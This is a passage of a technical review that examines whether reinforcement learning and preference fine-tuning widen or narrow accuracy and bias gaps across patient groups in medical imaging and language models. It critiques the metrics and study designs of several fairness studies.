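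Compared with ordinary GRPO, clustering gave a smaller F1 gap on QoQ-Med3 but a larger one on MedGemma. On QoQ-Med3, the gap was 7.2 percentage points with clusters, 8.1 with random clusters and 9.2 with ordinary GRPO. On MedGemma, the gap was 9.2 points with clusters and 7.5 with ordinary GRPO, although average F1 was also higher with clusters (34.8% against 31.3%). The headline claim that the method raises F1 by 12.5% without demographic labels refers to this average on MedGemma, where the gap was wider.

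### Whether ordinary GRPO widened the gap

To tell whether reinforcement learning widens gaps, we need to know whether ordinary GRPO's gap grew during training, as claimed. The separate claim that its gap was larger than EQPO's after the same amount of training only compares the two methods.

EQPO's developers measured the F1 gap every five training steps and report that fairness worsened under the baseline methods and improved under EQPO. In the first version of their paper, they reported only that EQPO's gap was smaller than GRPO's and that the difference between the two kept growing. That could happen even if both gaps shrank. If both methods started with a 12-point gap, and GRPO ended at 10 points and EQPO at 5, GRPO would also have narrowed the gap, but by less.

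The appendix gives detailed scores for each group after training but not before. Readers therefore can't calculate how much the gap changed for each group, or tell whether a wider gap came from the worse-served patients losing accuracy or from the others gaining more. The study also had no comparison model trained with extra SFT instead of reinforcement learning. The claim that the gap grew under GRPO is direct evidence on the question, but it rests on a summary of training curves.

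The final scores don't consistently favour larger groups. On CheXpert, where women are a minority, MedGemma had an F1 of 0.32 for women and 0.25 for men after ordinary GRPO. Qwen2.5-VL also scored higher for women. The gap may have existed before training, but it can't be mainly due to an advantage for the larger group.

Other reinforcement learning methods left different gaps, and the ranking of methods by gap size depended on the base model. On MedGemma, the RLOO method had an average F1 gap of 11.7 points, compared with 7.5 for GRPO. On Qwen2.5-VL, RLOO's gap was 6.9 points and GRPO's was 8.2. A result for one algorithm and one model is therefore weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

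### EQPO compared with ordinary GRPO

In the headline result, EQPO's F1 gap on QoQ-Med3 was 42.7% smaller than ordinary GRPO's. The table shows this result and those for the other measures and models, all in percentage points except average F1. The figures for MedGemma and Qwen2.5-VL are averages over four training runs.

| Measure | QoQ-Med3, GRPO | QoQ-Med3, EQPO | MedGemma, GRPO | MedGemma, EQPO | Qwen2.5-VL, GRPO | Qwen2.5-VL, EQPO |
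|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 gap | 9.2 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 7.2 | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| Sensitivity gap | 10.4 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 6.8 | 7.9 | 5.6 |
| False-positive gap | 8.5 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Predictive parity gap | 16.6 | 22.7 | 20.9 | 13.0 | 17.9 | 15.4 |
| Average F1 | 30.1% | 30.2% | 31.3% | 32.8% | 26.0% | 26.6% |

EQPO had the smaller F1 gap on all three models, but on MedGemma the difference was only 0.3 points, less than the standard deviation across GRPO runs (0.6 points). GRPO had the smaller sensitivity gap (which the developers call equal opportunity) on MedGemma and the smaller predictive parity gap on QoQ-Med3. On Qwen2.5-VL, the predictive parity gap varied so much between GRPO runs (a standard deviation of 9.2 points) that the results don't show which method had the smaller one.

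On chest X-rays alone (the CheXpert dataset), however, EQPO had a wider F1 gap than ordinary GRPO, at 8.4 points compared with 6.1, although it raised MedGemma's average F1 from 26.7% to 32.2%. Scores for both sexes were higher with EQPO, but women's were further ahead of men's, so patients may well be better off with that model despite the wider gap.

### Models that give every patient the same answer

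Some of the gaps in these experiments have little to do with how well a model serves each group. The task in ISIC-2020 is to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant, and about 98% of the test images are benign. MedGemma's published rates after EQPO training are exactly those of a model that always answers "benign", in every age band. Such a model is right on about 98% of the images but detects no cancers in any age band, so its sensitivity gap is zero.

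In the detailed results for ordinary GRPO, MedGemma found about 7% of the malignant lesions in patients aged 51 to 75 and none in the other age bands. Always answering "benign" removes this small gap by missing that 7% too, which is a clear case of levelling down.

GRPO can get stuck once a model always answers "benign". Its ten answers are then all right on benign images and all wrong on malignant ones, so neither kind of image gives a training signal. With no penalty for drifting from the starting model, nothing pulls the model back, and EQPO's reweighting can't do so either. Qwen2.5-VL had the same problem under ordinary GRPO, giving every patient the same answer on the ISIC-2020 skin lesions, the mammograms and the head CT scans.

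A model that gives every image the same answer can also appear to perform better in one group than in another. The mammogram task has five categories, and the developers average sensitivity over the categories that occur in each group. Such a model scores 1/5, or 20%, in a group where all five occur, but 33% among the patients over 75, who had only three of the categories. MedGemma trained with EQPO gives every mammogram the same category and has exactly this gap of 13.3 points.

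Another problem is that when a model never predicts a category, the developers' predictive parity calculation counts its share of wrong predictions in that category as zero. MedGemma trained with ordinary GRPO sometimes answered "malignant" and was wrong, which raised its error rate, while the EQPO version avoided this by never giving that answer. A similar effect occurs in the mammogram task. For patients aged 26 to 50, the age group that fared worst under GRPO, these two datasets account for about 70% of EQPO's improvement on this measure. EQPO's advantage in predictive parity on MedGemma is therefore weak evidence that its positive diagnoses are more reliable.

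Overall accuracy can also hide that a model has come to depend less on the image. Wang (2026), in *From Reward Signal to Visual Utility*, used SFT to train a small version of Qwen2.5-VL on questions about medical images. Accuracy on 2,000 test questions rose by 1.1 points, which could be due to chance. But the image started helping the model on 155 questions and stopped helping on 203. An audit of patient groups could include the same check by testing whether the model's answers change when it gets a different image.

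### Results that depend on a few images

Small groups strongly affect these gaps. In PAD-UFES-20, the published rates for patients aged 18 to 25 are consistent with a group of eight test images. In the detailed results for Qwen2.5-VL, ordinary GRPO got six of them right and EQPO got four. The developers average F1 over diagnoses, and one diagnosis apparently had a single image, so this two-image difference lowered the group's F1 from 0.92 with GRPO to 0.36 with EQPO.

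The largest gap between age bands, averaged over the six datasets with published group scores, is about 16 points for ordinary GRPO and 5 for EQPO. If GRPO had also scored 0.36 on those eight images, its average gap would have been about 7 points. Most of EQPO's apparent advantage by age here therefore comes from doing worse than GRPO on two images of young patients' skin.

Other test sets contain fewer patients than images or recordings. The head CT dataset has 515 test images, but the full dataset covers only 82 patients, with about 30 images each. Images from the same patient resemble each other, so these 515 provide much less information than images from 515 separate patients would. If the developers kept each patient's six recordings together, the 96 test recordings in COVID-BLUES would come from about 16 patients, or about four per age band.

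The appendix also gives two conflicting sets of group scores for EQPO on MedGemma. For men in CheXpert, F1 is 0.34 in one and 0.29 in the other. The first figure makes EQPO's sex gap on that dataset smaller than ordinary GRPO's, while the second makes it larger. On HAM10000, one table shows EQPO raising F1 by 9 points for patients aged 51 to 75, while the other shows it lowering F1 for all four age bands. The tables may come from different training runs, which would mean that EQPO's effect on individual groups is unstable.

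The spread between runs helps readers judge the averages, but the developers report it, along with detailed group scores, only for MedGemma and Qwen2.5-VL. Readers therefore can't check whether QoQ-Med3's reduction in the F1 gap, which is the largest, comes from a few images or from the model always giving the same answer.

### Adding a judge's scores

One short experiment in the appendix is closer to preference fine-tuning. A language model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, scored the reasoning in each answer from 1 to 5, and the developers added this score to the reward for a correct diagnosis. They trained QoQ-Med3 for 50 steps with EQPO and with a version of GRPO that showed the model small patient groups more often. The sensitivity gap was 6.0 points with EQPO and 7.6 with this version of GRPO, and EQPO did better on ten of eleven measures.

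The experiment shows that EQPO's reweighting can work with a judge's scores. It doesn't show whether adding the judge widened or narrowed the gap, because the comparison included neither the starting model nor ordinary GRPO. The developers also didn't report how accurately the judge scored reasoning for different patients.

A judge's scores would change which images give a training signal. If all ten diagnoses for an image are wrong but the judge scores them differently, the rewards differ and GRPO can update the model. The model may then learn to explain a wrong diagnosis more convincingly. For a group whose images the model can't read, the judge's scores would have more influence on training than the correctness of the diagnosis does.

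### Reinforcement learning on X-ray reports

Rewards for written reports also vary continuously. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* used GRPO with 16 reports per X-ray. The first stage rewarded a weighted combination of three metrics that compare the model's report with the radiologist's. The second added a reward for fewer clinical errors, as counted by a language model. Sixteen reports will rarely all get the same score, so nearly every X-ray would give some training signal.

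Continuous scores have a different weakness because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can make small differences count as much as large ones. Three reports with scores of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 get the same advantages as three with scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If a model writes uniformly poor reports for some patients, the small differences between their scores may be mostly noise in the metric, but GRPO would still give them as much weight as larger differences. This is an inference from the formula, and researchers could test it by measuring how much the scores for one X-ray vary in each patient group.

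The resulting model, UniRG-CXR, scored higher than the second-best model in every group by sex, age and race. This comparison doesn't show how reinforcement learning changed the gaps, because the second-best model wasn't UniRG-CXR's own SFT version. The researchers had trained that version as the starting point for reinforcement learning, and could have measured the change by scoring it on the same patients.

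The absence of significant differences between groups also doesn't rule out a moderate gap, which could easily go undetected because the CheXpert Plus test set has only 200 studies. If half were from women, the difference between the sexes would have a margin of error of about 0.28 standard deviations of the report score, and the margins for smaller groups would be wider.

The same researchers had four radiologists check reports against the X-rays. UniRG-CXR left out an average of 0.88 clinically significant findings per report, compared with 0.98 for GPT-5 and 1.28 for MedGemma. Unlike the automatic metrics, this count includes findings that the radiologist's original report may have omitted. Repeating the review with the SFT version, and breaking down both sets of results by patient group, would show whether reinforcement learning changed which patients have findings missed.

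## Language models compared before and after alignment

Developers of text-only language models often publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved after each training stage. Researchers can therefore score the same model before and after a stage. Most of the research on medical images does not include this comparison.

Most of these studies use "alignment" for everything that turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chatbot. That usually means SFT followed by preference fine-tuning, so a change measured across both stages doesn't isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning. Some studies measure how often a model is right for each group, while others measure what it associates with a group or whether its decisions change with a patient's stated identity. Only the first kind of study measures a subgroup gap in accuracy. None of the studies used medical images.

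### Accuracy by dialect and language

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, tested two base models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and four chat models built on them. For three of the four chat models, they could also test the version after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) but before preference tuning.

One test used transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word and the other guesses it. The players spoke American, Nigerian or Indian English, and the model had to name the word. Before alignment, accuracy was about the same in all three dialects, at around 5% for Llama 2 and 8% for Mistral. The table shows how many percentage points each of two kinds of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) added to Mistral's accuracy.

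| Model after SFT | American English | Nigerian English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +29.3 | +20.3 | +15.2 |
| OpenChat | +36.3 | +27.9 | +20.3 |

Accuracy rose for every dialect after alignment, but the gap between American and Indian English grew by 14 points in one model and 16 in the other. Across all the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1 points.

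The preference stage had far less effect. DPO turned Mistral SFT into the chat model Zephyr, and accuracy rose significantly only for American English. Reinforcement learning turned OpenChat into Starling without significantly changing accuracy in any dialect. Ryan and colleagues suggest that this stage also widens the gap, but a significant gain in one group and non-significant changes in the others don't show that the groups gained different amounts.

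The effect of SFT is also less certain than it looks, because a model that is right only 5% to 8% of the time for every group has little room for a gap. Base models tend to continue a text instead of answering a question about it, so SFT may have revealed existing differences in understanding. Comparing the SFT version with the preference-tuned version largely avoids this problem, because both follow instructions.

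Of the before-and-after studies here, this one is closest to measuring accuracy by patient group. It scores each answer as right or wrong and uses transcripts from real speakers, whereas the largest dialect audit of reward models relied mainly on machine-translated text. The study's result could matter directly for a chatbot that patients talk to, but it applies to X-rays only by analogy.

Results across nine languages were more favourable. On a multiple-choice reading test, alignment significantly improved performance in most languages and significantly reduced it in none. On a second test, in which the model had to find the answer in a passage, Tülu and Starling improved in most languages, but Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine.

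The SFT data probably explain much of the difference. Tülu's developers meant to train it on English, but about 13% of its examples were in other languages. Zephyr's examples were 99.9% English. Every chat model got worse at finding answers in Bengali, the language of only 71 of Tülu's 1.3 million examples and none of Zephyr's. A modest amount of data from other groups can therefore help them, but Tülu's reading scores rose more in English than in the other languages, so the gap widened.

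Ryan and colleagues also compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. Agreement was higher with Americans than with Jordanians, by 0.3 points for Llama 2 and 4.5 points for Llama 2 Chat. This comparison measures agreement with rater groups, so it provides little evidence about errors on patients.

### Which groups a model associates with a disease

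In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) compared how language models associate diseases with demographic groups before and after alignment. They calculated the probability each model assigned to sentences such as "[disease] patients are usually [group] in America", using ten wordings. For each of 89 diseases, they used these probabilities to rank six racial and ethnic groups and, separately, three genders.

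Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs of groups in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. For Llama 2 70B, the average tau between the base model's rankings of racial groups and those of the SFT and DPO versions was at least 0.8, so about 90% or more of the pairs kept their order. The rankings changed noticeably in two other versions: Meta's chat model, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Meditron, which received additional pretraining on medical text.

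The chat model also had different training data, so this doesn't establish that reinforcement learning changes associations more than DPO does. The overall rankings can hide smaller shifts. In English, every aligned version of Llama 2 70B ranked women first for more diseases than the base model did, and ranked Black people first for fewer.

None of the alignment methods brought the models' rankings closer to the real ones. For the 15 diseases with official US figures, no model's tau with the real ranking exceeded 0.35. The median was −0.05, about what guessing would give, so DPO mostly preserved associations that were already wrong.

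Chen and colleagues measured associations rather than diagnoses, so a model that assigns the wrong probabilities to these sentences can still recognise the disease on an image. Doctors also use correct information about prevalence, so a model's use of it isn't an error.

### Studies that tested only finished models

*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, *PLOS ONE*, 2026) tested ten aligned models, including ChatGPT-4o, Gemini-2.0-Flash and six sizes of Qwen3. The study did not test any model before alignment, so it can't show what effect alignment had.

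In the first task, a model assigned words such as "compliant" and "non-compliant" to one of two patient groups. The bias score runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias. A model that gave 80% of the favourable words to White patients and 80% of the unfavourable ones to Black patients would score 0.6. The average score for race was 0.61.

In the second task, the model wrote short profiles of two patients, for example one White and one Black, then chose which was more likely to follow medical advice. Stronger word associations predicted more stereotypical choices. These choices depend on stated identity, but the model invented the patients and had to choose between them, so the test doesn't measure how often a model is wrong about a real patient.

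Jia and colleagues conclude that current alignment methods fail to eliminate implicit bias. Their results support that, but the average of 0.61 doesn't show whether alignment reduced the bias or increased it, since the average before alignment could have been 0.8 or 0.4. Base versions of most of the Qwen3 models are public, so researchers could repeat the word task on them for comparison.

Other clinical audits have the same limitation. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes FairMedQA, which turns 801 patient cases into 4,806 pairs of questions that differ only in the patient's demographic details. The accuracy of twelve models varied by 3 to 19 points between groups. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), adding a demographic description to a clinical question changed the answer in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%). MedGemma's answers changed least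 often. A changed answer isn't necessarily wrong, so FairMedQA's accuracy scores are more informative about errors. Running such a test on a model's SFT and preference-tuned checkpoints would measure how the preference stage affects its answers to medical questions.

### The starting point changes what DPO does

In *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2024) separated the stages of alignment most cleanly. They tested four base models before fine-tuning, after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone, after direct preference optimization (DPO) alone, and after SFT followed by DPO. The models completed prompts such as "Alex is genderfluid and", and the researchers used a classifier to label whether the text portrayed the person negatively.

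The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often this happened for transgender, nonbinary and other gender-diverse people than for people described simply as men or women.

| Model | Base | SFT only | DPO only | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

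SFT widened the gap by an average of 3.2 points, and DPO after SFT widened it by another 1.8. Nearly all of the second increase came from Pythia 6.9B and Llama 7B. When DPO started from the base model instead, it narrowed the gap in both Pythia models, left it about the same in Llama 7B and widened it in Llama 13B.

The effect of DPO thus depended on the starting model. Medical developers usually run SFT first, so the last column is more relevant to them. In Kobayashi and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, SFT on radiologists' reports made the model miss more disease, which is a reason to check a medical model for gaps both before and after the preference stage.

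The measure of negative completions has little to do with diagnosis. A completion can count as negative because it describes discrimination. After DPO, for instance, Llama 13B wrote about a bigender person who feared being fired if her bosses found out. Such a sentence may reflect a stereotype of tragedy, but there is no correct completion to compare it with.

### A slight imbalance in the preference pairs

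In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) traced associations between gender and occupation from pretraining data to alignment. They had three versions of the open model OLMo 7B write more than 3 million texts about people in 220 occupations and counted words such as "she" and "him". They scored each version by its average distance from an even split between men and women, so a score of 0.35 means an average split of 85 to 15.

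| Texts about | Base | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Construction and extraction | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Healthcare support | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

On average, the texts became more gender-balanced after SFT and slightly less balanced after DPO. The base model mentioned women too rarely, while the DPO version over-represented them in most occupations. For healthcare jobs, both stages moved the texts further from an even split.

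Both the chosen and the rejected answers mentioned men more often, but the imbalance was smaller in the chosen ones (12.8% compared with 20.4%). Thaler and colleagues suggest that this difference pushed the model towards mentioning women. DPO learns from the difference between chosen and rejected answers, so it can push the model too far towards women even when the chosen answers still favour men. In CheXalign, DPO similarly turned a slight difference in length into a large one. If chosen reports mentioned a finding slightly more often for one patient group, DPO could exaggerate that difference too.

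The comparison with the base model is flawed because the base model completed unfinished statements, while the SFT and DPO versions answered questions. The comparison between SFT and DPO is therefore sounder. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026), a study of simulated survey respondents, avoids this problem by testing the aligned model with both the base model's prompt and the usual chat prompt, which separates the effect of training from the effect of the prompt. It still couldn't separate the effects of SFT and preference fine-tuning, because the public checkpoint had undergone both.

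### Stereotypes can rise and fall in the same model

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) tested whether three Pythia models and Llama 7B agreed with 1,152 stereotypical statements about 24 groups. Agreement rose from less than 40% before alignment to more than 80% afterwards, whether the preference stage used reinforcement learning or direct preference optimization. Most of the increase came from supervised fine-tuning.

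The researchers suggest that the models had learned to agree with users in general. The test can't rule this out, because a model that agreed with every statement would get the worst possible score. The test also measures overall agreement with stereotypes, not a gap between groups.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B. On direct questions, the model's agreement with negative statements about Black people fell from 49.6% to 8.1% after alignment. But when the model had to pair the words "black" and "white" with negative or positive words, the share of stereotypical pairings rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where random pairing would give 50%.

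Sun and colleagues argue that alignment made the model less likely to interpret "black" and "white" as races, so its safeguards didn't activate. The aligned model's rate was 38.5% when they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, and 93.6% when the prompt made clear that "black" and "white" were colours. Part of the increase may therefore reflect associations with colours rather than people. The result is weak evidence about a medical model that receives a patient's race in plain words or can infer it from an X-ray.

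A newer study seems to link GRPO to more stereotyping. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained to reason step by step with ordinary instruction-tuned models. With neutral instructions, the instruction-tuned models gave stereotypical answers an average of 4.9% of the time. The average for the three models trained with GRPO-style methods was 14.4%, the largest increase of any training method.

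DeepScaleR, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, accounts for almost all of that average. It gave stereotypical answers 43.0% of the time, while the other two models did so 0.0% and 0.2% of the time.

The instruction-tuned models were also the wrong baseline for measuring GRPO's effect, because DeepScaleR and DeepCoder, two of the three, began reinforcement learning as distilled models that had learned to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. Kini and colleagues tested those distilled models too, so their results allow a closer before-and-after comparison. The table shows the percentage of stereotypical answers.

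| Instructions to the model | DeepScaleR 1.5B, before | After | DeepCoder 14B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 39.0 | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Ignore content rules | 25.0 | 22.8 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Ignore content rules and hate a named group | 23.0 | 19.7 | 54.0 | 57.0 |

Reinforcement learning changed the rates by at most about 4 points, and two of the six rates fell. Most of the small model's high rate was there before GRPO. The training also rewarded good reasoning, such as correct answers in mathematics and coding, rather than outputs that a judge ranked higher. The study is therefore poor evidence that preference fine-tuning increases stereotyping, and it does not measure accuracy by group.

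### Wider, narrower or unchanged

The table sorts the comparisons by training stage. "Wider" includes stronger stereotypes and associations, which are not gaps in accuracy.

| Comparison | Measure | Effect of SFT | Effect of the preference stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan and colleagues, dialects | Accuracy | Wider | Little change, possibly wider |
| Ryan and colleagues, opinions (Llama 2) | Agreement with countries | Not separated | Wider over both stages |
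| Chen and colleagues (Llama 2 70B, race) | Associations with diseases | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged with DPO |
| Ovalle and colleagues | Negative portrayals | Wider on average | After SFT, wider in two models, little change in two |
| Thaler and colleagues | Gender and occupation | Narrower on average | Slightly wider |
| Li and colleagues | Agreement with stereotypes | Wider | Small compared with SFT |
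| Sun and colleagues | Racial stereotypes | Not separated | Over both stages, narrower on direct questions, wider on word pairs |
| Kini and colleagues | Stereotypical answers | Not separated | Little change with GRPO |

The studies disagree partly because they compare different stages of training. SFT usually had the larger effect, so a study that treats alignment as one step can easily attribute SFT's effects to preference fine-tuning. In the comparisons that separated the stages, preference fine-tuning after SFT never clearly narrowed a gap. This is modest evidence that it tends to widen gaps, because it comes from a few studies of small, older models, mostly with one training run for each version.

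Differences in measures and data explain much of the remaining disagreement between results. Llama 3 appears less or more biased after alignment depending on whether the test uses direct questions. Li and colleagues used preference data that partly rewarded helpfulness, which may have taught their models to agree with users. Tülu and Zephyr were trained on SFT data with very different mixes of languages.

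### What might carry over to patients' images

A model's associations between patient groups and diseases could affect diagnosis when an image is unclear. Suppose a model combines evidence from an X-ray with an assumption about how common a disease is, and alignment halves the assumed odds for one group. An estimated 50% chance of disease would fall to 33%, which could change the answer, while a 95% chance would fall only to about 90%. The harm would fall mainly on patients with subtle signs, but none of these studies tested whether alignment changes diagnoses in this way.

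A reward model's bias doesn't always carry over to the language model trained with it. Ryan and colleagues used Starling's reward model to score different countries as answers to questions such as which has the best flag. The resulting ranking closely matched Americans' opinions in a 2017 survey, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Yet the language model's own ranking of countries barely changed after training with this reward model. The researchers attribute this to the absence of such questions from preference training.

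Preference fine-tuning on X-rays would offer less protection against a judge's mistakes, because the training images resemble those the model will later read. If the judge often misranks reports for one patient group, those mistakes would occur on the same task the model is learning.

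## Preference fine-tuning designed to narrow gaps

Developers can also design preference fine-tuning to narrow gaps by changing the preference pairs, the choice of training cases, the reward model or the training objective. Researchers have tried all four, but only the method of choosing training cases has results by patient group for a model that reads images. The other three were tested on text, two of them with groups unrelated to patients.

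### Ranking answers against a neutral reference

Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, built preference pairs to stop medical language models from changing their advice when a patient's race or gender changes. They began with about 1,500 medical questions and processed each one in four steps:

1. A "teacher" model, Google's Gemini, answers the question with no demographic details in it. This is the reference answer.
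2. The teacher rewrites the question to include a gender, race or ethnicity that a program has drawn at random from a list.
3. The model in training answers the rewritten question twice.
4. A text-embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, measures how close each answer is to the reference. The closer answer becomes the chosen one and the other the rejected one.

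The researchers then trained on the pairs with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no frozen copy of the starting model:

$$L_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log \pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log \pi_\theta(y^-\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of an answer in word fragments, so the loss compares average log-probabilities per fragment. The margin $\gamma$ is how far the chosen answer should score above the rejected one.

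Both answers in a pair are about the same stated patient, and Poulain and colleagues acknowledge that the chosen one isn't necessarily fairer. The method should work because the reference stays the same whichever identity the question mentions, so training should make the answers for different identities more alike.

They tested two general models (Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2) and two medical ones (Meditron and OpenBioLLM) on written patient cases. The models had to decide whether to offer pain medication and whether to refer the patient or order advanced imaging. They also had to rate their agreement with statements such as "This patient is exaggerating their level of pain." The researchers varied the patient's race and gender in otherwise identical cases. For the yes-or-no decisions, they measured the largest difference in probability between any two groups.

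Before this training, OpenBioLLM's probability of recommending imaging differed by more than 15 percentage points between groups in six of ten cases, and by as much as 35 points in one. Afterwards, the average differences were smaller for every model in both yes-or-no tests, and the differences in the agreement ratings were no longer statistically significant. The method worked almost as well when each model was its own teacher, so the effect doesn't depend on copying a stronger model. But the study had no comparison model trained on the same questions without demographic details, so some of the improvement could come from additional training of any kind.

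A model that refused pain medication to most patients, whatever their race, would show no gap but would still give bad advice. The researchers checked for a loss of quality on 500 questions from PubMedQA, a test based on research abstracts, and found no major drop in accuracy. However, each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, and questions about abstracts don't test whether a model has become too reluctant to treat pain.

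### Stable answers do not mean equal accuracy

Swapping the patient's stated identity tests whether a word such as "Black" affects the model's answer. It doesn't measure how accurately the model reads X-rays from each group. Suppose a model ignores the text and detects fluid around the lungs in 90 of 100 White patients who have it, but in only 60 of 100 Black patients who have it. Changing the race in the prompt would change none of its answers, so the swap test would find no gap even though sensitivity differs by 30 percentage points.

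In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) ran a swap test on 286 published radiology cases. They wrote eight versions of each patient's history, combining four races or ethnicities with two sexes, and asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for a diagnosis. The models received either the images or a written description of them. When given the images, GPT-5 diagnosed 48% to 51% of cases correctly.

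The researchers conclude that the models are biased, but their evidence is weak. Ten of 216 comparisons by race and four of 72 by sex were statistically significant. They did not correct for the number of tests, and chance alone would produce about 11 and 4 significant results at the usual 5% threshold. Even if no comparison had been significant, the models could still have been biased, because the images were the same in all eight versions and the test therefore could not detect whether a model reads one group's images less accurately.

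A better test for images compares different patients. Bhosale and colleagues paired real X-rays from different groups when the recorded findings matched and the images looked alike, then compared the scores of the reports. FairLLaVA had smaller gaps than LLaVA-Rad in all six comparisons. The result still depends on the recorded findings being equally complete in every group.

Extending Poulain and colleagues' method to X-rays would be difficult. Developers can delete a patient's race from a written question, but models can recognise race from the X-ray itself, and there is no race-neutral version of the image to use instead. The teacher model would have to read the same X-ray as the model being trained and might make the same mistakes.

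### Training on the hardest cases

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in AI-Based Medical Text Generation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) first used MIMIC-CXR to look for gaps between patient groups in models that write or summarise chest X-ray reports. They scored the text with ROUGE, which counts words and phrases shared with the reference, and with CheXpert precision, recall and F1, which compare the conditions mentioned in the two texts.

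Performance was generally worse for men than for women on both metrics, but the age and racial groups with worse performance differed by metric. ROUGE scores were higher for women, patients under 65 and Black patients in both tasks. In 15 of 18 comparisons, CheXpert scores were higher for women, patients aged 65 or over and White patients.

The researchers also compared groups defined by two attributes and found significant differences in 16 of 18 comparisons. The difference in CheXpert scores between Black men and White women was larger than the difference between races or between sexes.

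The metrics may explain part of the pattern. Reports with longer references tended to have lower ROUGE scores (a correlation of −0.21), and groups with more positive findings tended to have higher CheXpert scores (0.26). Chen and colleagues also blame small numbers of training cases, for example among older patients. But by their own counts, 55,902 of the 102,238 training cases (55%) were in the older group, so the percentages in their table appear to be swapped. If the counts are right, older patients had lower ROUGE scores despite making up most of the training cases.

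In another experiment, they oversampled men to match the number of women, but the imbalance remained. Men already supplied 49% of the cases, so this added only about 3% more male cases, too few to test whether oversampling works.

Their remedy changes which cases in each training batch affect the model. Instead of using the whole batch $B$, training uses only the fraction $\gamma$ with the highest combined loss:

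$$B^{*} = \mathrm{Top}_{\gamma}\,\{\, i \in B : L_{\mathrm{CE}}(i) + L_{\mathrm{rank}}(i) \,\}$$

$L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the ordinary SFT loss. For $L_{\mathrm{rank}}$, the researchers sort several candidate reports on the same patient from best to worst by ROUGE and CheXpert score. This loss penalizes the model whenever it doesn't score a candidate above the next one by a set margin. If the margin is 0.10 and the model scores the two candidates 0.50 and 0.45, the penalty is 0.05. The method therefore combines SFT with preference fine-tuning that uses an automatic judge.

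Chen and colleagues describe this as selectively optimising the underperforming groups, but the formula doesn't include patient groups. A group gets more weight only if a larger share of its cases have a high loss. If a batch is 25% group B and 75% group A, and the method selects 40% of group B's cases but only 20% of group A's, group B's share of the training rises to 40%.

The method doesn't require anyone to record patients' race or age, but a case can have a high loss because its reference report is wrong. If one group's reference reports leave out more findings, the model could therefore be trained more on those omissions.

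Gaps shrank by 35% on average, while overall scores typically changed by less than 2%. In report writing, ROUGE scores rose for men, older patients and White patients, the groups that had been behind on that metric. The other groups' scores mostly did not fall significantly. This suggests that the gaps narrowed at least partly because the groups that were behind improved.

A 2% change is still consistent with levelling down. If two groups scored 40 and 38, lowering the first score by 0.7 points, which is less than 2%, would narrow the gap by 35%. Ruling this out requires the scores for each group.

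The 35% is also hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues define their gap measure in two ways. Their text describes it as the best group's score minus the worst group's, but their formula takes the average absolute difference between individual cases from two groups. The formula would give a value above zero even if both groups had the same range of scores, and that value would also shrink if the reports simply became more uniform in quality.

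### Constraining the reward model

Choi and colleagues propose FARO, a method that acts on the reward model. A reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula to give the preferred output in each preference pair a probability, $p$. FARO limits how far the average of $p$ can differ between groups, in one of three ways.

| Constraint | What has to be nearly equal across groups |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Average $p$ over all pairs |
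| Equalized odds | Average $p$ over the pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, and separately over those it ranks wrongly |
| Counterfactual fairness | Average $p$ over pairs that share another attribute, such as an age band |

Despite its name, the third constraint doesn't involve changing anyone's identity. A medical version could compare patients with the same finding.

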